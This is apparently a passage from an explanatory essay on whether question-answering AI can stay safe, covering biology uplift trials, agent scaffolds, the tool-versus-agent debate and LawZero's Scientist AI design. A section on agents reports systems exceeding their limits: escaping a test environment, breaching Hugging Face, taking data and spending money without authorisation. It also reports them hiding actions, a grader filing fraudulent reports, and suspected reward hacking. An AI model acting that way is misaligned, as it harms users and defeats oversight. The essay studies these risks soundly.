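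Armstrong did see one advantage in having people carry out the plan. They will stop if its first steps are obviously terrible, whereas an agent might continue. The flaws people are most likely to catch too late are those that cause harm late in the plan or all at once.

### Which answers people can check

A formal proof is about the easiest kind of answer to check. When OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, it included a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows from the rules, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how strange the reasoning looks. If the proof leaves out a necessary step, the check fails. People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant, but a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

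Models have also made it easier to put proofs into a form that a program can check. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who completely distrusts the model can still trust the result, as long as the checking program works.

There is no comparable way to check a plan to reduce a country's debt over twenty years. Economists can compare the plan with their models and with history, but they won't know the result for two decades, and even then nobody will know what would have happened under another plan.

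Medical advice is easier to check than that, but much harder than a proof. Chemists can make Yudkowsky's cancer protein and doctors can test it on patients, so people don't have to take its main benefit on faith. Rare harms are another matter. If a treatment kills one patient in 100,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 3% chance of including even one such death:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

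A two-year trial also can't detect damage that takes twenty years to appear. People can reduce the danger by introducing a plan in gradual, reversible steps and by preferring plans whose failure would show early. This is slower, and if the disease is killing people, more may die during the delay.

### How often people act on wrong advice

Claude misled people in the quiz experiment because the researchers had told it to. A laboratory trial gives some evidence about unintended mistakes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models.

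In one task, participants first chose DNA pieces from a supplied collection. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, even though this step required only a computer and should have suited them well. Participants who used the models requested materials sooner than the others did, but their requests were correct about as often.

Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND later reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that 60 people in the model group requested materials, and that the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the correct ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces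 with the wrong method.

The models may not have caused every error, but Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Participants became more sceptical and rated the models less helpful in week eight than in week two, but general scepticism isn't enough for a beginner to identify which instruction is wrong.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They still have trouble putting a whole plan together. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete laboratory procedures in the same area of biology. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. Most of its failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would routinely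 catch, and it rarely failed because it didn't know the basics.

Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for that biologist. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, ten attempts would leave about two of the 50 tasks unsolved, since 0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04. GPT-6 Astra left 14 unsolved, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Even when one of the ten attempts succeeds, the user still has to work out which one.

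In the laboratory, a wrong piece of DNA fails obviously and wastes a week. A catastrophe would need a flaw that stays hidden while many people act on it, or one whose effects they can't reverse, and nobody can test this by experiment. But the trial shows that people will act on advice they can't judge, even after they have become less confident in its source. As models improve and obvious errors become rarer, people may have less reason to look for subtle ones.

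### Measuring uplift

Mistakes like these also get in the way of somebody who wants to make a weapon. To find out how much a model would help such a person, researchers measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI's help compared with the means they already had. They usually assign people at random to work with a model or with only the internet, and then compare the two groups:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with only the internet

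A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found just as quickly provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

Language models can help novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts in some tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

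The Active Site trial tested whether this advantage carries over to the laboratory. Its tasks simulated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and four hours' practice with language models, but no instruction in biology.

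| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences is statistically significant. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and they were more likely to reach each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

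The main result is reassuring, but the evidence is weak. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did each task separately instead of as one continuous project.

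The reanalysis weakens the common interpretation of the result, that a lack of hands-on skill would stop a novice whatever a chatbot recommended. Twelve people in the model group completed the DNA task. That is 21% of the 56 who were thought to have chosen the right materials, but 41% of the 29 who actually used the right pieces and the right method. The higher figure may overstate how much good advice helps, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, bad advice caused some of the failures, and newer models give better advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

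Trained scientists may also be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). State-backed research groups were among the users, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. Trained scientists already have laboratory skills and are better at spotting a wrong answer. A model might save them months on a difficult problem. A trial with beginners can't measure that benefit, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

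### How developers classify their models

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence exists. In 2025, they released models with extra safeguards, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic focused at first on biological weapons because the consequences could be so severe.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same verdict on Claude Fable 5, and said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in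 August, updated the CB-2 threshold, so verdicts from before and after it may not be strictly comparable.

A CB-1 rating is compatible with a trial in which novices gained little. The trial used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1, and it measured what beginners managed to do with them in eight weeks, whereas the rating describes what a model could contribute. A developer also has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, since contributing to a pandemic would be much worse than inconveniencing researchers through too much caution.

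Blocking dangerous answers can considerably inconvenience people with legitimate questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a question about a dangerous virus may come from someone developing a vaccine or someone planning an attack, and skilled attackers know how to make their work look ordinary. Its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos to organisations it has vetted. Whether the underlying model is dangerous therefore depends partly on who is asking and which questions it will answer.

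### Whether misuse is a different risk

Mueller holds that machines have no will of their own, so he could reply that all these harms are human acts. That seems right about blame, since a person who releases a pathogen is responsible for doing so, and the chatbot is no more a murderer than a chemistry textbook is. But premise 4 is that a system without goals, presence in time or a body cannot bring about a catastrophe. We can test that by asking whether catastrophes would be more likely with the system than without it.

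To use invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people attempt a biological attack over some period, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success using the internet alone. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. An AI system with an uplift ratio of 1.4 would raise it to 0.14. If the availability of help also tripled the number of people who try, it would rise to 0.42. Uplift trials can't measure this second effect because researchers recruit the participants. The increase in attacks would be due to the system, even though people carried out all of them.

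Misuse is a different risk from an AI with aims of its own, in the sense that it calls for different remedies. Removing all of a system's goals does nothing to stop a poisoner from using it, and a perfectly obedient system would be more useful to a poisoner than a system that sometimes refuses. Refusing dangerous requests, vetting users and having suppliers check who is buying do help. But misuse still makes premise 4 false if the uplift is large enough.

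Mueller's reply works less well for people who act in good faith. A health ministry that carries out a flawed plan never intended the harm, and the flaw came from the answer. When a bridge collapses because of a design mistake, we usually say the engineer helped cause it.

The amount of work left to the human also varies. A biological attack would still take weeks of skilled work by hand, and the attacker could fail at any point. An attack on computers might take much less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Without those tools it could still write attack code, but the user would have to run it, report any errors and paste in the corrected version.

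## Why question-answering systems are turned into agents

A short program can run a chatbot's code and report the errors back to it, because neither step takes much judgment. The same is true of many other tasks, such as booking a hotel. Premises 1 to 3 may therefore be true of a system when its developer releases it and false a week later, because someone wanted it to book a room rather than list hotels.

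### A loop in a few steps

A scaffold that turns a language model into a simple agent works like this:

1. Send the model the task, with descriptions of the tools it may use.
2. If the output contains a request for a tool, run that tool.
3. Add the request and its result to the text, and send all of it to the model again.
4. If the output contains no request, show it to the user and stop.

A "tool" here is a function that the program can run, such as one that sends an email. This use of the word is unrelated to Karnofsky's "tool AI".

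Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* turns a plain chatbot into an agent in under 350 lines of code. In one example, the program has two tools, one for reading a room's temperature and one for turning on the heat. The user asks it to check the living room and turn on the heat if the temperature is below 40°C. The model first outputs a request to read the temperature. The code runs that function, adds the result, 25, to the text and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to turn on the heat, so the code runs the second function and adds a note that the heat is on. On the third call, the model outputs an ordinary sentence telling the user that it has turned on the heat, and the loop ends.

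No room actually got warmer. The first function always returned 25, and the second only returned a sentence about the heat. The model had no way to tell, because it only turned text into more text. In a real version, the surrounding code would carry out the actions. Whether the model acted as an agent or an adviser depended on a few words in the user's instruction, which told it to "use the right tool" for the heating. In a run without those words, the same model in the same program read the temperature, denied that it could control physical devices and explained how a person could turn on a heater.

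*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back to the user. Each call still fits premise 2, but the whole system can carry on with a long job. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He deliberately doesn't require a user to set the goal, because one model can now set it for another.

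Building an agent that works well is harder than building a basic one. *Build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe* warns that hardly any commercially valuable agents were built with such a simple recipe, and that reliable ones have needed much more code to guide each step. According to the paper, agents should need less of this code as models improve.

Still, a developer who sells programmers access to a model can't easily limit it to answering questions, because any of those programmers can write the loop that turns it into an agent. The loop is the "master" program that Jaan Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. The developer could offer the model only through a website and block automated use, but would then lose every customer who wants an agent.

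### What people gain by stepping aside

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives two reasons to expect people to prefer agents, one of which is economic. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and most would be happier if the car drove itself. Having a person approve each step also slows the work down.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a slow step matters. If an AI does a share p of a job and becomes s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

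1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose an AI works on something for nine hours and a person then checks it for one hour. Here p is 0.9, so even an infinitely fast AI would make the job only ten times faster, because the hour of checking remains.

| Speed of the AI | Total time with the check | Total time without it | How much faster the job is without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
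| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |

Dropping the human check on an AI's answers hardly helps while the AI is slow, but it becomes very tempting once the AI is fast, particularly if a competitor has already dropped it.

People may also get worse at checking. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including trivial ones such as mouse slips.

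Chess players risk only a game, however, while a firm may risk much more. If one job in 100 contains a mistake that would waste 1,000 hours, and an hour of checking always catches it, each check saves ten hours on average, no matter how fast the AI is. A sensible firm would therefore keep checking. But firms usually count only their own losses, so a firm may still gain by skipping the check if the mistake would mostly hurt other people.

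Grey and Segerie (2025) restate the economic argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The instruction "send this email" suits a tool, but "increase customer satisfaction" suits an agent because whoever gives that instruction doesn't know in advance which emails to send. Grey and Segerie call the incentives "inexorable", which seems too strong. A law that made firms pay for harm to outsiders would change those incentives, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

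### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better, because they can choose what data to learn from and how much computation to spend on it. To see how much the choice of data can matter, suppose a new glue fails above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees. A system that picks its own tests can try 50 degrees first and then keep halving the range, so ten tests narrow the limit down to about a tenth of a degree:

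100 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.098

With tests at random temperatures, it would need about 2,000 to do as well on average.

This is a real advantage, but a system could have most of it without acting directly on the world. It could recommend the next test and let a person carry it out, as Karnofsky proposed. Ten rounds of testing would then mean waiting ten times for someone to heat the glue, which is the economic argument again. Many of the other choices that Gwern lists happen inside the computation, such as which part of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep working. A reasoning model makes choices like these while producing only text.

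Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. This is good evidence for training by trial and error, but AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, and the finished program could display its moves for a person to play. Access to the world matters more where nobody has a good simulation. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a system that only studies recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from.

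A system can also become more like an agent without gaining any new way to act. YouTube once chose its recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. Google then used reinforcement learning to account for each recommendation's later effects. According to a talk that Gwern quotes, this was YouTube's largest single improvement in two years, and the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". The system still only displayed suggestions, but its training now favoured suggestions for their later effects on people.

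Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. Let T be the set of all the ways a tool can behave, A the set of all the ways an agent can behave, and V a measure of how well some behaviour performs. An agent can do anything a tool does, simply by communicating and taking no other action, so T is a subset of A. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller one:

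max V over A ≥ max V over T

The proof is valid under two assumptions, both of which Gwern states. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the losses. The formula compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but training may not produce the best possible version of either.

Suppose letting a system act saves an hour on every job, but in one job in 1,000 the system does something it shouldn't, and the damage takes 2,000 hours to repair. On average, it saves one hour per job but adds two hours of repairs. A perfect agent would have held back in that case, so the proof is still correct, but the buyer of this agent would have done better with a tool. V may also leave out harm to everyone except the buyer. Gwern also allows that someone could accept the proof and believe that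 agents and tools end up equally intelligent.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

A question-answering system's own answers might also lead to its becoming an agent. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that when people ask a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, the AI is one of those resources. If it is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a long series of steps that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or it could ensure that people keep consulting the AI and always follow its advice.

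Armstrong describes the tool as motivated to bring this about, but the argument does not depend on that. A program that ranks plans by how well they would work could put this one first because it would work best.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another commenter found the scenario too vague. Armstrong answered that a toy case where the argument holds is easy to invent, and that the real question is how far the argument generalises.

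If the manager of a small shop asks a chatbot how to deal with 500 customer emails a day, a sensible answer now is to set up an agent. The same is probably true of any long job with many steps, though not of a simple factual question such as the capital of Peru. The advice isn't sinister, and the manager can turn it down. A plan that removed human control without mentioning it would be more worrying, but people reading the plan are more likely to notice a step that gives a program access to the company's bank account than to notice a drug's effect on the heart in twenty years.

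A third commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. ChatGPT has developed in much this way. OpenAI added web search, then memory, then the ability to carry out tasks, and each addition was useful.

### Whose forecast held up

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying to Gwern, agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.5 went into the next-token predictor, which learned from a fixed collection of text. He called this predictor an "intelligence forklift" and thought that a light adapter was enough to turn it into a chatbot. On this view, tools and agents would specialise, and very large predictors would continue to supply most of the intelligence.

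The figure of 99.9% is out of date because developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. It was never a good measure of danger either, because a part of the system that takes little computing power to build can still direct what the whole system does. But Barak was right that prediction from fixed data could supply a great deal of general ability. This also makes confinement harder to maintain. If most of the computing power needed to build an agent goes into a model that already answers questions, anyone with access to that model can add the rest with relatively little computing power.

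In 2023, members of an online forum discussed whether Karnofsky's forecast or Gwern's had been more accurate. One thought both had been fairly wrong, because the new models were more general than Karnofsky's side had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". Testers had to coax GPT-4 through tasks that seemed well within its abilities. Another thought it hardly mattered for safety whether a system was an agent, since a plan good enough to steer events is dangerous whoever carries it out. A third expected agents to arrive by default, and would admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people or learn as they went, and nobody had coordinated to prevent agents from being built.

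Two years before that deadline, the best systems already take long series of actions. For example, Bolin says an agent like Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request.

Companies also sell agents to the public. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots in September, less than a day after delaying its next model over safety concerns. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and runs on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had written laboratory protocols in the biology tests. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request, using whatever accounts the user connects. Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026) reports that they became available to subscribers paying $20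 a month on 2 December. Dots compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

Karnofsky claimed that a generally intelligent tool was possible and that we should expect generally intelligent systems to be tools by default. The first claim has held up well, since models could answer questions in almost every field before they could do much by themselves. This surprised people who thought general ability would require agency. The second claim has done badly because companies turned those models into agents as soon as the agents worked well enough to sell.

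Gwern was right that people would buy agents. The evidence for his claim about intelligence is more mixed. Reinforcement learning made models much better at reasoning, but they got most of the knowledge they reason with from predicting fixed text. Many people who could now use an agent still use question-answering systems because they just want an answer.

### Agents that overstepped

The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then began to publish other cases in which its agents had acted without authorisation. There were 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent took data from a government website without permission, and another spent someone else's money to complete a task. In both cases the model's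 written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, and the model went ahead anyway. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases only months afterwards.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, from several companies, in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR began the list in early 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. None of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all.

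The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and otherwise relied on what companies chose to report. But it excludes tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the incidents are harder to dismiss as artificial.

These cases are strong evidence about what happens when people remove confinement. Once a scaffold carries out a model's requests automatically, a bad request takes effect before anybody reads it. The cases also show that an agent can do damage without a persistent goal. As far as we can tell from the published accounts, the agents that took the data and the money were trying to finish their assigned tasks, which is the kind of aim that is consistent with premise 1.

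The same evidence is partly reassuring about systems that only answer questions. If the model had not been connected to anything, its request to spend the money would have been only text, which a person could have read and refused. OpenAI evidently sees the value of limiting such connections, because it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That restores some confinement during development, but customers can still connect the finished product to their email.

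The network that made those requests could also be used behind a chat window, which is less reassuring. Bengio suspects that earlier training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. A question-answering system trained the same way might learn to hide a gap in an argument or invent a figure. The incidents don't demonstrate this, since they all involved systems that could act. The experiments on o3 are better evidence about plain answers. In those experiments, later snapshots sided more with the grader even on short programming problems.

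The most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, involved a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader. A grader only has to answer whether a piece of work is good enough. According to Forlini, this one tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. It could try this because the system OpenAI used could also take actions, even though the job required only answers.

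## Whether a system can be trained to answer without wanting anything

If OpenAI had stopped the grader from uploading files, it could not have tried to send fraudulent reports, but its training would have been the same. To make premise 1 true by design, developers have to change how the system learns. The most developed attempt is Scientist AI, designed by the Montreal non-profit LawZero. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

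In early 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, which combines a world model that produces theories to explain data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions. The University of Sydney's *Is it possible to build an honest AI* (2025) says that Scientist AI would differ from most current systems by reporting how confident it was in each answer and explaining its reasoning so that people could check it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). The design aims for a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two. A chatbot without tools already has few affordances, so limiting goal-directedness is the difficult part.

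In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned the proposal into a mathematical argument. They attribute unintended goals to imitation of human text and training for approval, the same two causes Bengio gave for that year's misbehaviour, and they try to remove both. Developers would first convert source texts into records of who said what, then train a predictor on those records. Ordinary code would decide which of the predictor's answers to release.

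### Texts recorded as claims

According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, Scientist AI estimates what is probably true instead of predicting what a human would say next. This requires training data that separates facts from things people have merely said.

Every record in the dataset is therefore either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has been run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset would record only that the Society stated this in 2025. The format also works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" makes no claim, but it can be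 true that Bengio said it.

Suppose a drug company's brochure says that compound C lowers blood pressure. Developers could record this in either of two ways:

| Kind of record | What the dataset contains | What the predictor must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Factual observation | Compound C lowers blood pressure. | The drug works. |
| Communication act | The company's 2026 brochure stated that compound C lowers blood pressure. | The company said that the drug works. |

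If the developers choose the communication act, whether the drug works becomes a latent variable, something nobody has observed and the predictor has to infer. Suppose that one compound in five works, and that the company would print the claim with a probability of 0.9 if the drug worked and 0.6 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(drug works | brochure) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

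The brochure raised the probability only from 20% to 27%, because the company would probably have printed it even if the drug didn't work. A report of the same benefit from an independent hospital would then raise the probability to 75%, assuming the hospital had an 80% chance of reporting the benefit if the drug worked and a 10% chance if it didn't.

The same applies to text that expresses goals. If a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, the dataset records that a novelist wrote those words. The predictor has to explain why someone wrote them, perhaps because readers enjoy such scenes, but it is not trained to beg.

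Bengio and colleagues say what this conversion must achieve but don't supply a finished method, and the line between facts and communication acts is not always clear. One of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers inferred from many measurements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also counts the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as factual, whereas Bengio and colleagues' paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts. The predictor takes every factual record as true, so later evidence can't easily correct a false claim recorded as a fact. Recording most text as communication acts limits this danger.

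### The predictor and its explanations

The predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities before any data arrive. The prior is meant to favour simpler explanations. Training minimises a loss J(Q), which is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a problem this large, so Q can only approximate it.

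Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on what the answers will cause. It can still be wrong, just as a weather model can forecast a storm badly without having any preference about whether the storm arrives.

The predictor can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, a trained model that suggests unobserved statements that might bear on the question. Suppose somebody asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer suggests that there may be a storm. If the predictor gives the storm a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with a storm and 0.1 without one, the answer is

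0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

If the system's direct answer was 0.6, its answers are inconsistent, and training penalises that. Current language models are not trained this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which their probability judgments broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. For example, a company may say that a drug works because the drug does work. This rule gives the predictor practice at judging facts in fields where nearly all the evidence consists of people's statements. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail over rival explanations because one fact can explain many texts. If the drug works, that helps explain the company's brochure, the hospital's report and the letters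 from grateful patients, which would otherwise need separate explanations.

### What the guardrail withholds

The code around the predictor includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to check the consequences of its own answers. The designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the code asks how likely H would be if the answer went out and how likely it would be if it did not. It withholds the answer if

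logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α

where logit stands for log-odds, as in the reward-seeking experiments, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability to this, and a 30% probability to harm if that figure is released. If the probability of harm without the answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (a difference in log-odds of about 3.7). The system returns "noprediction" instead of the 55% figure.

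This arrangement puts any concern for consequences, like the choice between self-consistent forecasts, in code that people can read. LawZero also expects the design to resist some familiar tricks. For example, the system would treat a message telling it to ignore its previous instructions only as a record that somebody wrote those words.

Small risks could still add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, which is under the threshold. If the effects accumulate, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10 and multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rule to each answer does not guarantee that a long series is safe, and they suggest a fixed risk budget for the whole series. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false if a doctor needed to know within a minute whether two drugs were safe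 together.

### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that a predictor is never rewarded for steering events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Under this method, the training loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice between saved versions must not depend on the actual, expected or desired consequences of releasing the predictor's answers.

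| Training signal | Does the condition allow it? |
|---|---|
| A score for explaining records of past bank failures | Yes |
| A penalty for probabilities that contradict one another | Yes |
| Training to predict what would happen if a forecast were published | Yes |
| A reward for answers that human raters like | No |
| A reward for answers after which the user comes back | No |
| Keeping the saved version whose published forecasts turned out best | No |

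The condition excludes reinforcement learning from human approval and reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, which together make up much of what developers do after pre-training. It is less clear whether the condition excludes rewarding a model for answers that a program can check. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on what readers do with it, but the o3 experiments suggest that training for capability can still teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. Scientist AI avoids this problem because its predictor only learns to match the posterior for a fixed dataset.

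The condition allows developers to add records of what happened after one model's release to the next model's dataset, but not to use those results to choose which kind of predictor to build. A company that kept whichever design led customers to renew their subscriptions would be selecting for influence over customers, even if no single training run broke the condition. So the condition applies to the developer's behaviour as well as the software.

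Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition based on symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should make no difference to the training process. They illustrate what this would rule out with a number z that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, where a higher forecast of "up" makes an upward step more likely. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of "up" minus one half. A fully consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

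b(−z) = −b(z)

To steer the number towards 5, a predictor would have to push upwards from both 3 and −3. The formula rules this out, because an upward push from −3 requires an equal downward push from 3. But the symmetry doesn't prevent a predictor from steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The predictor can push down from 3 and up from −3.

The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. A real bank's failure is not a mirror image of its survival, so the formal condition may do little to stop a predictor from favouring one of them. Under the plain-language condition, the predictor would still get no reward for doing so. It is not yet known how the two versions of the condition relate, and the formal one is hard to test from a system's answers.

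### The safety theorem

Removing the reward for steering doesn't rule out a predictor that steers by accident. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, A, compared with never answering at all. The ideal posterior Pₙ supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same value of J. If νₜ is the distribution of predictors that training might have produced by step t, the theorem is

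νₜ(dangerous predictors) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so the share across all bands is too.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 1, which is no limit at all on a probability. The theorem requires only that C be finite and that a technical condition hold on which predictors training can reach. Whether it is reassuring depends on the sizes of C and R, and nobody can compute either directly.

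The case for a small R is that the theorem is meant for harms that take many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 healthy users. Suppose the chatbot could do this only through 100 harmful messages to each user, all of which the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

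0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

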